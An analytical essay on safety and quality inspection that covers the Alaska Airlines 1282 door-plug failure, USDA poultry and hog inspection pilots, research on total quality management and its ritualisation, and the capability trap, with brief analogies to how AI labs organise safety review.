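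No inspector examined the closed plug, because no record called for an inspection. The next day an inspector gave final approval to the paperwork for the rivet repair. Her job was to confirm that other people had signed for each step, so she didn't look at the plane. She couldn't have seen the plug anyway, because workers had already covered it with the cabin wall. The plug moved gradually upwards over 154 flights before it came off.

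The inspection was therefore missed because the paperwork was missing. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blames inadequate training, guidance and oversight of Boeing's procedure for removing parts, and does not mention the earlier plan to cut inspectors. Boeing had had trouble getting staff to follow that procedure for at least ten years, so the problem was older than the plan. Boeing's rules still required an inspection of the plug's closure, but a worker had to create a record first.

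An inspector making a routine visit to that part of the cabin might have noticed the four empty holes. The NTSB thought there had been one such opportunity, since somebody might have noticed that the bolts were missing if Boeing's staff had correctly recorded the work they deferred around the plug. But the published account doesn't connect any particular inspection that Boeing removed in 2019 with this fault.

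The accident shows a different weakness in second-person inspection. Boeing's quality inspector could refuse to sign, and had refused twice over the rivets. But for the plug, the inspector depended on the worker to report that there was something to inspect. Employing more inspectors doesn't make this kind of check independent of the makers' information. Boeing's records from 2018 to January 2024 show 62 occasions when workers opened or removed a door plug, each with the proper removal record. They can't show how often workers skipped the paperwork, because the search could find only openings that somebody had documented.

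Inexperience made such an omission more likely. Boeing had lost many veteran workers when it slowed 737 production and during the pandemic, and then quickly hired new ones, many with no manufacturing experience. The door team learned on the job, without a list of tasks to master or a record of who had mastered them. Four of the five members the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with the 737's doors and had never opened a plug.

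### Boeing and its regulators since the accident

Boeing now argues for more inspection. Soon after the accident, it announced extra inspections at its own factories and at Spirit's, calling them "one more layer of scrutiny". After the FAA audited the Renton factory, Boeing told staff that most of the failings involved not following approved procedures, and again listed more layers of inspection among its remedies.

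The FAA also began relying less heavily on Boeing's own checks. It capped production of the 737 Max, kept more of its own inspectors at Boeing and Spirit, and insisted on approving each new Max itself, according to Fortune (2024). In September 2025, the FAA began to let Boeing approve some planes again, in alternate weeks. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB chair, had said in June that Boeing's new chief executive had made many safety improvements but that the company needed to do more, OPB (2025) reported.

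The NTSB put little faith in extra inspectors. None of the eight new recommendations to Boeing in its accident summary, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, is for more second-person inspections. The NTSB recommended clearer instructions, structured training, better analysis of human error, and a change to the plug's design to ensure that workers had closed it completely. Deming and Shingo would have approved of all of these. The NTSB also told the FAA to get better at spotting recurring faults, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's ineffective remedies for the removal procedure. The investigators therefore wanted both a better process and a more capable outside regulator, and did not treat either as a substitute for the other.

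### Slaughterhouses that sort their own carcasses

NASA and Boeing each changed many things at once and then had an accident, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the inspection cuts. Meat inspection allows a better comparison because the same regulator ran the old and new inspection systems side by side for years.

US law requires the government to inspect every carcass. In a traditional chicken plant, up to four federal inspectors stand beside a moving line and each examine as many as 35 birds a minute, looking for disease, leftover organs and faeces. They can't see salmonella, which causes far more illness than most of the defects they can see. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required plants to identify the points where contamination could occur and to control them, much as Shewhart would have advised. It then suggested that federal inspectors could do more good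 by checking those controls than by sorting birds.

In the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service began a pilot in which volunteer plants used their own staff to sort carcasses and remove defects, while federal inspectors supervised. The pilot eventually covered 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that government employees had to do the inspecting themselves. The service then placed a federal inspector at the end of each line, after the plant's sorters, and the court accepted this in 2002. Another inspector moved around the plant taking samples and checking records.

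The pilot therefore kept a separate final check, but the inspector had much less time to do it. Chicken lines in the pilot could run at 175 birds a minute, which left the one remaining line inspector about a third of a second for each bird. An inspector on a traditional line at full speed had 1.7 seconds.

### What the pilot could and could not show

The government's own evaluation, published in 2011, compared the 20 chicken plants in the pilot with 64 similar plants under traditional inspection. It concluded that the pilot plants performed at least as well on contamination. Their federal inspectors also did more food-safety checks away from the line. This is the closest to a controlled comparison in any of the three industries. Both groups made the same product in the same years under the same basic law, and a government laboratory tested samples from both for salmonella, so the result did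 not depend entirely on plant staff reporting their own mistakes.

But the plants had volunteered, and a company that expects to do well without federal sorters is more likely to volunteer than one that knows its birds are dirty. Choosing comparison plants of similar size can't correct for better managers or cleaner flocks. In *Weaknesses in Meat and Poultry Inspection Pilot Should Be Addressed Before Implementation* (2001), the General Accounting Office had already warned that the pilot had no control group and that its volunteers might not represent the industry. The service later added comparison plants, but by then it could not assign plants at random.

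The same auditors, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, returned to the subject in *More Disclosure and Data Needed to Clarify Impact of Changes to Poultry and Hog Inspections* (2013). They criticised the service for evaluating the chicken plants with data from two periods of two years, although the pilot had run for more than a decade. The service had not evaluated the turkey plants, because there were only five, yet it proposed to extend the new system to turkeys. It had not yet evaluated the five hog plants either. The auditors asked it to disclose these limits publicly.

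Even a randomized trial would have tested several changes at once. Pilot plants differed from other plants not only in who sorted the carcasses, but also in line speed, how federal inspectors spent their time, and the standards the plants had to meet. A good result might have come from the extra checks away from the line, even if sorting got worse. In that case, a plant that gave up federal sorters without gaining those checks would do worse.

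Critics focused on the sorting. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, obtained inspection records from pilot plants and reported in 2012 that company sorters often missed feathers, bile and pieces of organs. Many of these defects are unpleasant but harmless, and the records don't show how many a federal inspector would have missed at traditional speeds. A fair comparison would have required both kinds of sorter to examine the same birds and a third person to check them slowly afterwards.

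The results from the hog plants were also ambiguous. In 2013 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that the hog plant with the most citations in the country, nearly 50 percent more than the next plant, was in the pilot. It may have been dirtier than the others. Or, as with recorded injuries after a workplace inspection, the count may have been higher because people looked harder, since the plant's inspectors spent less time standing at the line.

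### The poultry and hog rules since 2014

The department made the new poultry system available to plants nationwide in 2014 and adopted a similar one for hogs in 2019. Both are voluntary, but the poultry rule required all plants to test for contamination at two points in the process. The department had proposed letting chicken lines run at 175 birds a minute, but after objections it kept the general limit at 140 and allowed the 20 pilot plants to continue at the higher speed. The hog rule removed the limit on line speed. In 2021 a federal court struck that part down because the department had not considered the danger to workers. In March 2025 the department announced that it would write new rules to allow faster lines for pork and poultry.

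The department predicted that the poultry system would prevent nearly 5,000 salmonella and campylobacter illnesses a year. Nobody can check this against national figures, because the two bacteria make more than two million Americans ill each year. Preventing 5,000 of those illnesses would lower the total by less than 1 percent, well within the normal variation from year to year.

Contamination tests are more sensitive, but the service changed its method two years after the poultry rule. Plants treat carcasses with antimicrobial chemicals, and traces left in a sample could keep killing bacteria on the way to the laboratory, making the bird look cleaner than it was. In July 2016 the service adopted a liquid that neutralises the chemicals. Williams and colleagues (2018), in the Journal of Food Protection, found that the apparent rates of both bacteria on chickens changed at the same time. A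 simple comparison of the years before and after the new inspection system would therefore mix the system's effect with that of the new liquid. The old method may also have made plants that used more chemicals look cleaner than they were, including plants in the pilot.

The government's case is still reasonable. Inspectors can't see salmonella, so moving them from the line to check the controls that prevent it could easily do more good than harm. The available figures don't clearly show that the pilot made chicken more dangerous, but they don't rule out a modest increase in danger, particularly for turkeys and hogs, because so few of those plants took part.

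Inspection results often have limited force, whoever inspects the birds. For most raw chicken, salmonella alone is not legal grounds for keeping it off the market. In 2024 the department proposed banning the sale of raw poultry with high levels of the most dangerous types of salmonella, but it withdrew the proposal in April 2025. An inspector can still remove a chicken with visible faeces on it, but a chicken that carries salmonella and looks clean will usually go on sale.

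## Whether total quality management worked, and where it became ritual

NASA, Boeing and the slaughterhouses each changed who checked a particular kind of work. Total quality management (TQM) went much further, making every department responsible for its own quality. It spread widely in the 1980s and early 1990s, but many companies were soon disappointed. National Academies Press' *Techniques for Making Organizations Effective* collects several discouraging surveys. McKinsey, a consultancy, found that 67 percent of TQM programmes more than two years old had ended for lack of results. When another consultancy, Rath and Strong, surveyed Fortune 500 companies, only 20 percent said they had achieved their quality objectives, and more than 40 percent said their initiatives were a complete flop.

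These figures mostly record what managers thought. A manager who expected higher profits within a year might call a programme a failure even though it was steadily reducing defects, and one who had championed it might defend it whatever its results. To learn whether TQM worked, researchers had to find out which companies really used it and compare them with similar companies that didn't.

### Companies that won quality awards

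In 1991 two business professors, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, set out to measure how TQM affected companies' finances. They treated a quality award as evidence that a company's programme was genuine. The best-known American award is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987. Its criteria include leadership, planning, staff management and customer satisfaction.

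Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?*, compared award winners with control firms from six years before the first award to three years after. The winners' mean change in operating income was 107 percent higher than the control firms', and their median change was 48 percent higher. For sales, the figures were 64 and 24 percent. The means are far above the medians because a minority of winners did extremely well, so the medians better show what a typical winner gained. The evidence that winners controlled costs better was weak.

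Quality Digest described the wider project, which covered nearly 600 winners, three-quarters of them manufacturers. Their awards came from some 140 organisations, including car makers that give prizes to their suppliers. The control firms were similar in size and faced similar industry conditions. From a year before the first award to four years after it, the winners' operating income rose by 91 percent, compared with 43 percent for the controls. The winners' total assets rose by 79 percent, compared with 37 percent.

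Judging by these averages, the winners mainly grew larger. Operating income per dollar of assets would have risen by about 7 percent for the winners (1.91/1.79) and 4 percent for the controls (1.43/1.37). This calculation is rough, since averages across many companies can't be combined exactly, but it doesn't suggest a dramatic gain in efficiency. Growth is still a good result, and the winners didn't raise profits by cutting staff. Their workforces grew by 23 percent, compared with 7 percent for the controls.

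Award judges could produce a result like this even if quality programmes did nothing. Suppose 500 companies are growing quickly and 500 slowly. Judges who favour successful companies might give awards to 10 percent of the fast growers and 2 percent of the slow ones. Fifty of the 60 winners, or 83 percent, would then be fast growers, compared with 48 percent of the companies without an award. This worry is realistic because Hendricks and Singhal themselves listed a focus on results among the values that the Baldrige criteria reflect.

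The timing of the gains partly answers this objection. *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* (Hendricks and Singhal, 2001) found that award winners' shares did no better than those of matched companies during the five years when the winners were putting their programmes in place. Over the next five years, they did better by an average of 38 to 46 percent, depending on the comparison group. If the judges had picked companies that had already been pulling ahead for years, some of the difference should have appeared earlier.

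In the wider project, the later period began a year before the award, so the judges may have already seen some of the success that the researchers counted as a result. The winners had also increased capital spending before the award more than the controls had, so new factories or equipment could explain some of their growth.

Iaquinto's study of large manufacturers and Japan's Deming Prize, *Can winners be losers?* (1999), is less encouraging. It warns that a company competing for a quality award may strain its resources, or focus so narrowly on winning that it neglects other parts of the business. Long experience with quality methods before entering might reduce this risk. But the warning is about competing for prizes, and a company can control its processes without competing for one.

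### Checking who had a programme

A company may say that it practises TQM without doing so. *Total Quality Management* (Hackman and Wageman, 1995) reports that researchers had seldom checked whether the practices were in use. Without that check, researchers who find no benefit cannot tell whether TQM failed or the company never tried it.

George Easton and Sherry Jarrell checked whether companies that appeared to practise TQM had serious programmes, and many did not. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) reports that the pair searched annual reports for specific methods such as control charts and improvement teams, looked for directors of quality, and consulted lists connected with the Baldrige award. Easton and Jarrell found 207 companies that seemed to have a programme, but 17 turned out to have none and 14 declined to take part. Easton, a former senior Baldrige examiner, interviewed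 a senior manager at each of the remaining 176, and he and Jarrell judged that 53 had made inadequate efforts. So 70 of the 193 companies they could assess, or 36 percent, had the outward signs of TQM without a serious programme.

In *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, Easton and Jarrell (1998) studied 108 companies that had started TQM between 1981 and 1991, after excluding another 15 for lack of financial data. They compared each company with a benchmark meant to show how it would have performed without TQM. Accounting results and stock returns both improved, and they improved more at companies with more advanced systems. Easton and Jarrell also tested whether staff cuts explained the gains, and the data did not support this.

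This is the best evidence that TQM improved companies' results, because companies did not have to win an award to be included. But Easton usually spoke to the director or vice-president of quality, who had reason to describe the programme generously, and he did not interview the workers who were supposed to carry it out. Companies with advanced systems may also have had better managers, who would have improved results without TQM.

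The findings also apply only to companies that made a serious effort. An executive about to announce a programme doesn't yet know whether the company will make one. If the companies that Easton and Jarrell excluded for inadequate efforts gained nothing, the average gain across all the companies that appeared to have TQM would be about a third smaller.

### Fewer defects but not always higher profits

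Profit is an indirect measure of quality. A pump maker might halve the leaks in its pumps and still lose money because a competitor has designed a cheaper pump. Sousa and Voss, in *Quality management re-visited*, describe two ways in which better quality can raise profits. Fewer defects mean less scrap and repair, which lowers costs. A better product can also win more customers or command a higher price. Even so, profits may not rise, for instance if reducing defects costs more than it saves.

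Sousa and Voss reviewed earlier research, leaving out work specifically about quality awards or ISO 9000. They found that quality practices had a strong effect on the quality of processes and products and on operations such as manufacturing cost and dependable delivery. The effect on business results was weaker and not always statistically significant. One group of studies, covering 184 manufacturers, found the same difference. Sousa and Voss cautioned that research of this kind can't establish what caused what.

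The movement's leading companies reported large reductions in defects. In 1991 the General Accounting Office examined 20 Baldrige finalists from the award's first two years. According to the National Academies Press chapter, errors or defects fell by an average of 10.3 percent a year and customer complaints by 11.6 percent, while return on assets rose by only 1.3 percent. At that rate, a factory would have about 42 percent fewer defects after five years. But these were finalists reporting their own results, and the auditors did not establish whether the quality programmes had caused the improvement.

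The findings on defects favour the quality movement, and they matter more than the findings on profits for deciding who should check safety. But most of them concern ordinary defects. Many of the studies measured conformance, or whether a product matches its specification, so they left out faults in the design.

The research also suggests that control charts and other technical methods need support from management. Sousa and Voss call these methods "core" practices, and they call the practices that create an environment in which people can use them "infrastructure". Much of the theory they reviewed holds that a company needs both. Kolesar (1995), in *Partial Quality Management*, observed that companies had gained little from control charts or quality circles used without a comprehensive approach. This agrees with MacDuffie's argument that the practices of lean car plants worked as a bundle.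 Even after a company trains its workers, its managers may not want to hear what those workers find.

### Reputation and executive pay

TQM may also have spread because adopting it impressed people. Staw and Epstein tested this on 100 of the largest industrial companies in the United States. Two of their measures came from press articles that linked a company with quality programmes, teamwork or giving workers more say. The third was whether the company was in Easton and Jarrell's sample, which included 36 of the 100.

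None of the measures predicted an improvement in the company's returns on assets, equity or sales, even over up to five years. Companies with TQM did become more admired. Fortune magazine surveys executives and financial analysts every year about large companies' reputations. Between 1991 and 1995, these companies gained about 0.35 points in the survey relative to the others, a noticeable gain of 0.4 of a standard deviation, after Staw and Epstein allowed for size, profits and earlier reputation.

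Respondents also rated companies that followed these trends as more innovative and better managed, but not as more financially sound. Staw and Epstein thought this made sense, since people are more easily swayed on qualities that are hard to verify. Press coverage and having a real programme each improved a company's reputation when Staw and Epstein controlled for the other, so respondents were not judging by publicity alone.

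Chief executives' salaries and bonuses rose more when their companies adopted TQM or attracted press coverage for these methods. Their long-term pay, such as stock options, showed no such effect. Staw and Epstein thought this was because boards use long-term pay to reward specific results and have more room to express confidence in an executive through salary and bonus.

These findings are weaker evidence against TQM than they may look. Staw and Epstein's estimate of its effect on financial performance was slightly positive but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of about 0.2 of a standard deviation to a gain of more than half a standard deviation. They also studied only very large companies, where the effect may be smaller. In Hendricks and Singhal's project, the larger award winners outperformed their controls by 22 percent in operating income, and the smaller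 ones by 63 percent. Some of the 64 companies in the comparison group may have had TQM programmes that Easton and Jarrell missed. Staw and Epstein thought that data from individual plants, or on defects and customer satisfaction, might have been more favourable.

The evidence on reputation is stronger, and reputation gives executives a motive to adopt total quality management even if it does little to reduce defects. An AI lab could likewise improve its reputation by announcing that it has built safety into development, whether or not its reviewers' work has improved.

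### Hospitals that adopted early and late

Hospitals show how the reasons for adopting TQM can change as it spreads. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used surveys and records from more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored TQM's practices to make themselves more efficient. Later adopters tended to take up the standard programme, which gained them legitimacy (the approval of people whose opinion they depended on), as measured by a national accreditation body's ratings.

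*Customization or conformity?*, as summarized on AcaWiki, predicted that having more partner hospitals with TQM would lead early adopters to depart further from the usual pattern and late adopters to follow it more closely. It also predicted that hospitals following the pattern more closely would gain legitimacy but be less efficient. AcaWiki reports strong support for the general theory.

For example, a hospital that adopts total quality management early and keeps losing test results might start by finding out where they go missing. Ten years later, a similar hospital could copy its neighbours' complete programme of committees, courses and slogans, and still lose test results because none of the committees deals with them. The accreditor could approve the programme anyway because it has the familiar committees.

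Copying may not account for all the difference in efficiency, because late adopters may also have had other problems. Weak managers, for example, might make a hospital both slow to adopt and inefficient. Copying can also save a hospital from repeating others' mistakes. The study measured efficiency, not deaths or medical errors, so it doesn't show that patients were less safe in the hospitals that conformed.

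### Success stories in five organisations

*The rhetoric and reality of total quality management* (Zbaracki, 1998) examined how managers come to believe in a programme that is achieving little. Zbaracki chose five organisations, some commercial and some in government, that were at different stages of adopting TQM and otherwise had little in common. He interviewed between nine and 16 people in each, according to AcaWiki's entry on the paper. He also observed their work and read their documents.

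Zbaracki found that managers heard success stories from other companies and designed their own programmes around them. They then picked out the results that made a good story, which encouraged managers elsewhere. This selection made the public account far too favourable without anyone needing to lie.

TQM's technical methods were harder to adopt than its language. Some staff didn't know what TQM involved, and its statistical methods intimidated others. Talking About Organizations' *Rhetoric vs. Reality* adds that the gap between rhetoric and reality widened over time, until workers at some of the organisations had little idea what TQM was. The statistics allowed Shewhart to tell a real problem in a process from chance variation. An organisation that drops them because they are difficult, but keeps the meetings and slogans, has lost much of the original method.

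Five organisations are too few to show how common this was. Some were also at an early stage, when even a programme that later succeeds may confuse its staff.

### Programmes that changed little on the shop floor

Peter Kolesar of Columbia Business School believed in TQM and worried that companies were discrediting it. He and his students had studied quality programmes at roughly 40 companies over a decade, and he had consulted for about a dozen. In his 1995 essay, he wrote that he was almost always disappointed when he looked closely. He didn't name the companies or say how he chose his examples, so nobody can check them, but they show in detail how a programme can involve a lot of activity and still be ineffective.

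One information technology firm had an elaborate quality programme and a chief executive who advised other companies and the government on the subject. Its sales staff could not understand the flowcharts and jargon, and in the company's culture no one could admit this. They filled in the forms the company needed to calculate its quality figures and went on selling exactly as before. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a procedure on paper while daily work goes on unchanged.

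An aerospace company had set a target of 3.2 defects per million "in everything we do", but circuit boards from one of its divisions were failing at a rate of nearly 150,000 per million, or 15 percent. Most of the logic chips on the boards were faulty, so inspectors in the assembly division routinely replaced them before testing the boards. The division that made the boards kept installing the bad chips because they were cheap and the assemblers bore the cost of replacing them. The inspectors were doing production work, like those at Deming's piece-work factory, and the quality programme had not changed this.

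The pressure often came from the top. The chief executive of a forest products company launched a full TQM programme, and four months later the company announced large job cuts. Staff were then supposed to help find improvements that might eliminate their own jobs. About a year into the programme, a newly trained quality engineer asked him what the most important thing was that the engineers could do for the company. He replied, "Keep that tonnage up." The engineers understood that the mills would go on skipping maintenance to meet their daily quotas. Department supervisors met under a poster of Deming's 14 points, the eighth of which is to drive out fear, but in those meetings they still hid problems for as long as they could.

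Kolesar thought TQM had achieved some successes. American cars were approaching Japanese quality, and Xerox and Motorola had used quality methods to recover from serious Japanese competition. But he thought most companies were carrying out only part of the method and publicising it as the whole. The best studies of performance are consistent with this, since they mostly cover companies that had convinced an examiner or award judge that their programmes were real.

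### ISO 9001 certificates

ISO 9001 certification should make decoupling harder, because an outside auditor compares a company's practice with its documents. A study published by David Levine and Michael Toffel in 2010 covered nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that had adopted the standard with similar ones that had not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards, and among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and pay.

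These are good results for a standard that many people dismiss as paperwork, but they don't show that the certified companies made better products. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can bring in orders even if nothing changes in the factory. Companies also choose whether to apply, and one that expects to grow has more reason to do so.

Levine and Toffel's injury figures are more relevant to safety. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not. If the fall was real, it may have been mainly in minor injuries, which add little to the total. The result is modest, but ISO 9001 is a quality management standard, and a company can meet it without trying to make its workers safer. The findings do not support the fear that standardised procedures make work more dangerous.

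The auditors' position is less reassuring, because a company usually chooses and pays the firm that certifies it, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. The company also normally knows when the auditors will come, so its managers have time to prepare. This is true even in repetitive work, for which the Columbia board thought the standard was better suited.

One of Kolesar's companies provides an example of such preparation, although its auditors came from elsewhere in the company. It made a health-care product that could injure or kill customers if it did not meet specifications. It had spent heavily on training staff to solve quality problems in teams, but plant managers knew that their bonuses depended on keeping production costs below budget. A year later, the auditors found that almost nobody was using the training. One plant had "dusted off" its quality process in the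 weeks before they arrived, which fooled neither the auditors nor the plant's staff. The auditors reported what they had found, but senior managers did nothing.

### Signs that a programme has become ritual

An outsider can look for ritual without judging anyone's sincerity. One sign is that managers count activity instead of defects. Kolesar's information technology firm could have reported that its sales staff had completed every form, but that wouldn't have shown how they treated customers. Counting the people trained or reviews held has the same weakness. Garvin avoided it in his study of air conditioners by counting service calls, which a factory can't reduce just by holding more meetings.

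Everyone also knows when the auditors are coming. The health-care company's plant revived its programme just before the audit, and an inspector who arrived on an ordinary day would have seen how little was going on. Announced visits are still useful because an auditor may need certain people to be present. A company can combine them with unannounced visits and compare the results, much as the Gujarat researchers did with their repeat readings.

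It also helps to ask when somebody last stopped a job because of a quality problem. At the aerospace company, a machine operator took a serious problem to her supervisor, who asked her what the shipment date was and how she was going to meet it. Workers who get that answer soon stop reporting problems, so the problems go unrecorded. At NUMMI, by contrast, workers routinely stopped the line. A clean record like Kennedy Space Center's could mean that the process is excellent. But if faults are turning up elsewhere, as they were on the aerospace company's circuit boards, it is more likely that people are working around them.

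The hospital study and Staw and Epstein's findings on reputation are reasons to ask why the organisation adopted the programme. If it did so late, in the standard form, after an accreditor or a large customer had begun to expect it, the programme may exist mainly to satisfy them. This is the least reliable of the signs, because a company can adopt a method under pressure and still use it well. If it does, its managers should be able to name a fault the programme was meant to reduce and show what has happened to it since. Kolesar put a similar question to managers at a company famous for benchmarking, the practice of measuring yourself against whoever does a job best. Few of them could say who, inside or outside the company, was best at what their own group did.

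## Why working quality programmes decayed

*TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes companies whose quality programmes brought some tangible improvements in products and services, then lost momentum and fell apart. Symbolic adoption can't explain these cases, because the improvements were real.

### How Analog Devices cut its defects

Analog Devices makes computer chips that convert signals between analog and digital form. In 1987 its founder and chief executive, Ray Stata, began a company-wide TQM programme. He hired a consultant, Art Schneiderman, as vice-president for quality, with the same rank as the heads of engineering and sales.

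Sterman, Repenning and Kofman studied the results in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (1994), using data the company gave them. By July 1990, defects in shipped products had fallen from 500 to 50 per million, and on-time deliveries had risen from 70 to 96 percent. The average yield, the share of chips that came out good, had risen from 26 to 51 percent. Making a chip took eight weeks instead of 15.

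Then the programme stalled. Two years later on-time deliveries were down to 89 percent, while defects and yield had stopped improving.

### The half-life rule

Schneiderman had noticed that when a company seriously tries to reduce a kind of defect, the number falls by a constant fraction in each period. The time it takes to halve is the improvement half-life. A team finds the most important cause, tests a remedy, and moves on to the next cause. If each cycle removes a fraction I of the avoidable defects that remain, and the team completes L cycles a month, then defects fall at a rate of φ = I × L. After t months their level is

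D(t) = Dmin + (D0 − Dmin)e^(−φt)

where D0 is the starting level and Dmin the lowest level the process could reach. The half-life is ln 2/φ, or about 0.69/φ.

Suppose machine operators remove 10 percent of the avoidable defects in each cycle and complete one cycle a month. The half-life of those defects is about seven months. If development engineers make the same progress per cycle but take six months for each, the half-life of their defects is about three and a half years.

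Analog used these half-lives to set targets and linked the targets to managers' evaluations. The fall from 500 to 50 defects per million is about 3.3 halvings. Over the three and a half years from the start of 1987, that is a half-life of just over a year.

### Why product development barely improved

Analog's data suggested half-lives of less than a year for yield, defects and production time, but more than three years for product development. On a production line, a few operators can change one setting, soon see the result, and rely on well-understood physics to explain it. An experiment in product development takes months and involves customers and several departments. By the time the result arrives, the market or the technology may have changed.

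Complexity does not fully explain why Analog's development time had not fallen significantly by July 1990. Even with a half-life of three years, the avoidable part should have fallen by more than half by then. Sterman and colleagues found that Schneiderman's staff had concentrated on projects likely to succeed early, because they needed results to persuade sceptics. Manufacturing improved first and so attracted more help, while the engineers saw little benefit and asked for little of it. Stata admitted that nobody in the company had known how to improve product development.

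AI research is closer to product development than to a chip production line. Each large model differs from the last, and a lab may not know whether a change in how it reviews models works until it builds the next one. Some of the work can improve faster, since a lab can rerun an automated test in hours. Labs therefore face the same temptation Analog did, to put most of their effort into whatever improves soonest.

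### From better chips to layoffs

Analog's success left it with more capacity than it could use. A company needs fewer workers when productivity rises faster than sales. If productivity grows at rate p, sales grow at rate s, and a fraction a of workers leave voluntarily each year, the company can avoid layoffs only while p ≤ s + a.

Until 1985 Analog's sales grew by an average of 27 percent a year, and in the boom years 10 to 20 percent of its workers left annually. At those rates, productivity could have grown by about 40 percent a year without layoffs. By the end of the decade sales were growing by less than 10 percent and fewer than 5 percent of workers were leaving, so the limit had fallen below 15 percent. The quality programme had roughly doubled capacity in three and a half years, or about 22 percent a year. Capacity is not quite the same as output per worker, but its growth was well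 above the limit.

Analog's pricing made things worse. The company set prices by adding a standard percentage to the cost of making each chip, so when that cost fell by 16 percent between 1985 and 1989, prices fell by 17 percent. Research, sales and administration improved more slowly, and their cost per chip fell by only 9 percent. As a result, operating profit per chip fell by 45 percent. The share price dropped from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990, and investment analysts complained that the company couldn't control its costs.

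In 1990 Analog cut its workforce by nearly 12 percent, in the first layoffs in its history, and moved about 150 manufacturing jobs to Asia. One manager recalled employees who had worked extremely hard on TQM and then saw their operation move to the Philippines. Schneiderman said the number of improvement teams grew until the layoffs, but afterwards people "didn't want to improve so much that their job would be eliminated". He also recalled that Hewlett-Packard, a customer, ranked Analog first among its top ten suppliers in 1989 and second among its ten worst after the programme stopped in 1991.

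A recession in the chip industry also hurt Analog, but from 1987 to 1990 the company did worse than the industry in sales growth and profit. To separate the causes, Sterman and colleagues built a computer simulation of the company and changed one policy at a time. Raising the standard markup by 5 percent avoided the layoffs. Promising never to lay anyone off kept commitment to the programme from collapsing, and by 1993 the simulated company had higher quality and profits than with the layoffs. But the promise worsened its finances at first, which increased the risk of a takeover. Financial trouble also took up managers' attention, and commitment in manufacturing still fell from nearly 100 percent in 1988 to 50 percent by 1991. Without TQM the simulated company did far worse, since its competitors improved anyway.

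These results come from a model of one company, and nobody had measured workers' commitment directly. But the model produced a second wave of TQM from about 1992, before the researchers had evidence of one. The real company had recovered by 1993, and its new improvement teams focused more on product development.

Some gains faded faster than others. Sterman and colleagues assumed that improvements built into equipment or factory layout would last, while those that depended on continuing human effort, such as delivery scheduling, would decay faster. Analog's figures fit this assumption, since on-time delivery slipped by seven percentage points and yield by only two. Like improvements built into equipment, Shingo's mistake-proofing devices keep working when people lose interest.

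More quality staff would probably have slowed the decay. Schneiderman's small group could coach the first few teams, but as the programme spread, line managers had to take over, often without enough training or time. A larger group could have spent more time with the development engineers. But it could not have corrected the prices or prevented the layoffs, and its salaries would have added to the indirect costs that were already reducing profits.

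Layoffs also interrupted the programme at Douglas Aircraft. Mathews and Katel (1992), in Newsweek's *The Cost of Quality*, reported that the company eliminated 4,000 jobs in 1990 and ended its TQM classes early. Many of the remaining employees wondered whether anyone still wanted their suggestions.

### The capability trap

A programme can decay without layoffs if people are too busy to keep it going. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies to explain how this happens, and calls it the capability trap.

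Workers can use their time to produce things or to improve how they produce them. *Getting Quality the Old-Fashioned Way* (Repenning and Sterman, 1997) gives the example of a paint shop whose products kept getting small scratches. Workers could repaint each scratched part to make it saleable, or they could find out what was scratching the parts. The cause turned out to be their own watches, jewellery and belt buckles. Gloves and aprons then prevented the scratches, so every later hour of work produced more good parts.

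But improvement takes time to produce results. Someone must find the cause of a problem and test remedies, some of which will fail, and meanwhile the factory loses the production those hours would have given. Skipping improvement raises output immediately. A supervisor who postpones maintenance can keep running a machine that would otherwise be idle, and it may run well for months before it begins to break down.

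Eventually output falls. Managers demand more effort, and workers who have no spare time can meet the demand only by spending even less time on improvement. That lowers output again and increases the pressure.

A hypothetical team has 100 hours each quarter and can make 10 pumps an hour. It spends 80 hours making 800 pumps and 20 hours on maintenance and improvement, just enough to keep its hourly rate steady. The next quarter's rate falls by 1 percent for every two hours cut from maintenance and improvement, and rises by 1 percent for every two hours added.

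Managers now ask for 840 pumps. Team A takes the hours it needs from its improvement time. Team B accepts a shortfall and increases its improvement time to 24 hours.

| Quarter | Team A: hours on improvement | Team A: pumps per hour | Team A: pumps made | Team B: pumps made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 10.00 | 840 | 760 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 9.80 | 840 | 775 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 9.52 | 840 | 791 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 9.13 | 840 | 807 |
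| 5 | 2.1 | 8.58 | 840 | 823 |
| 6 | 0 | 7.81 | 781 | 839 |
| 7 | 0 | 7.03 | 703 | 856 |

Team A meets its target for five quarters. By the sixth, it has no improvement time left to cut, and it makes fewer pumps than it did before the target went up. Even so, it makes slightly more pumps than Team B over all seven quarters, 5,684 against 5,650. A manager who left Team A after the fifth quarter would have met every target, and a successor would get the blame for the drop.

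The outcome depends on whether a team starts above or below 10.5 pumps an hour. A team that makes 11 an hour needs only about 76 hours to make 840, so it can meet the target and keep improving. Repenning and Henderson (2010), in *Making the Numbers?*, found a similar threshold in a model of companies that cut long-term investment to meet earnings targets. Such cuts do little lasting harm above the threshold but can start an accelerating decline below it. This would explain why managers often take shortcuts without disaster, and why getting away with one shortcut is weak evidence that the next is safe.

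In the pump example, a manager who looked only at output would see nothing wrong for five quarters, although the hourly rate had already fallen by 14 percent. A separate quality department could have reported the falling rate and the missed maintenance by the second quarter. That would have helped only if the department reported to someone other than the manager who set the target, or at least to someone willing to lower the target.

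### Why managers blame the workers

Repenning and Sterman argued that managers often learn the wrong lesson from experience and stay in the trap. Suppose managers press each worker for the equivalent of six more productive hours a week. Workers find two hours by taking shorter breaks and browsing the web less, and take the other four from training and improvement.

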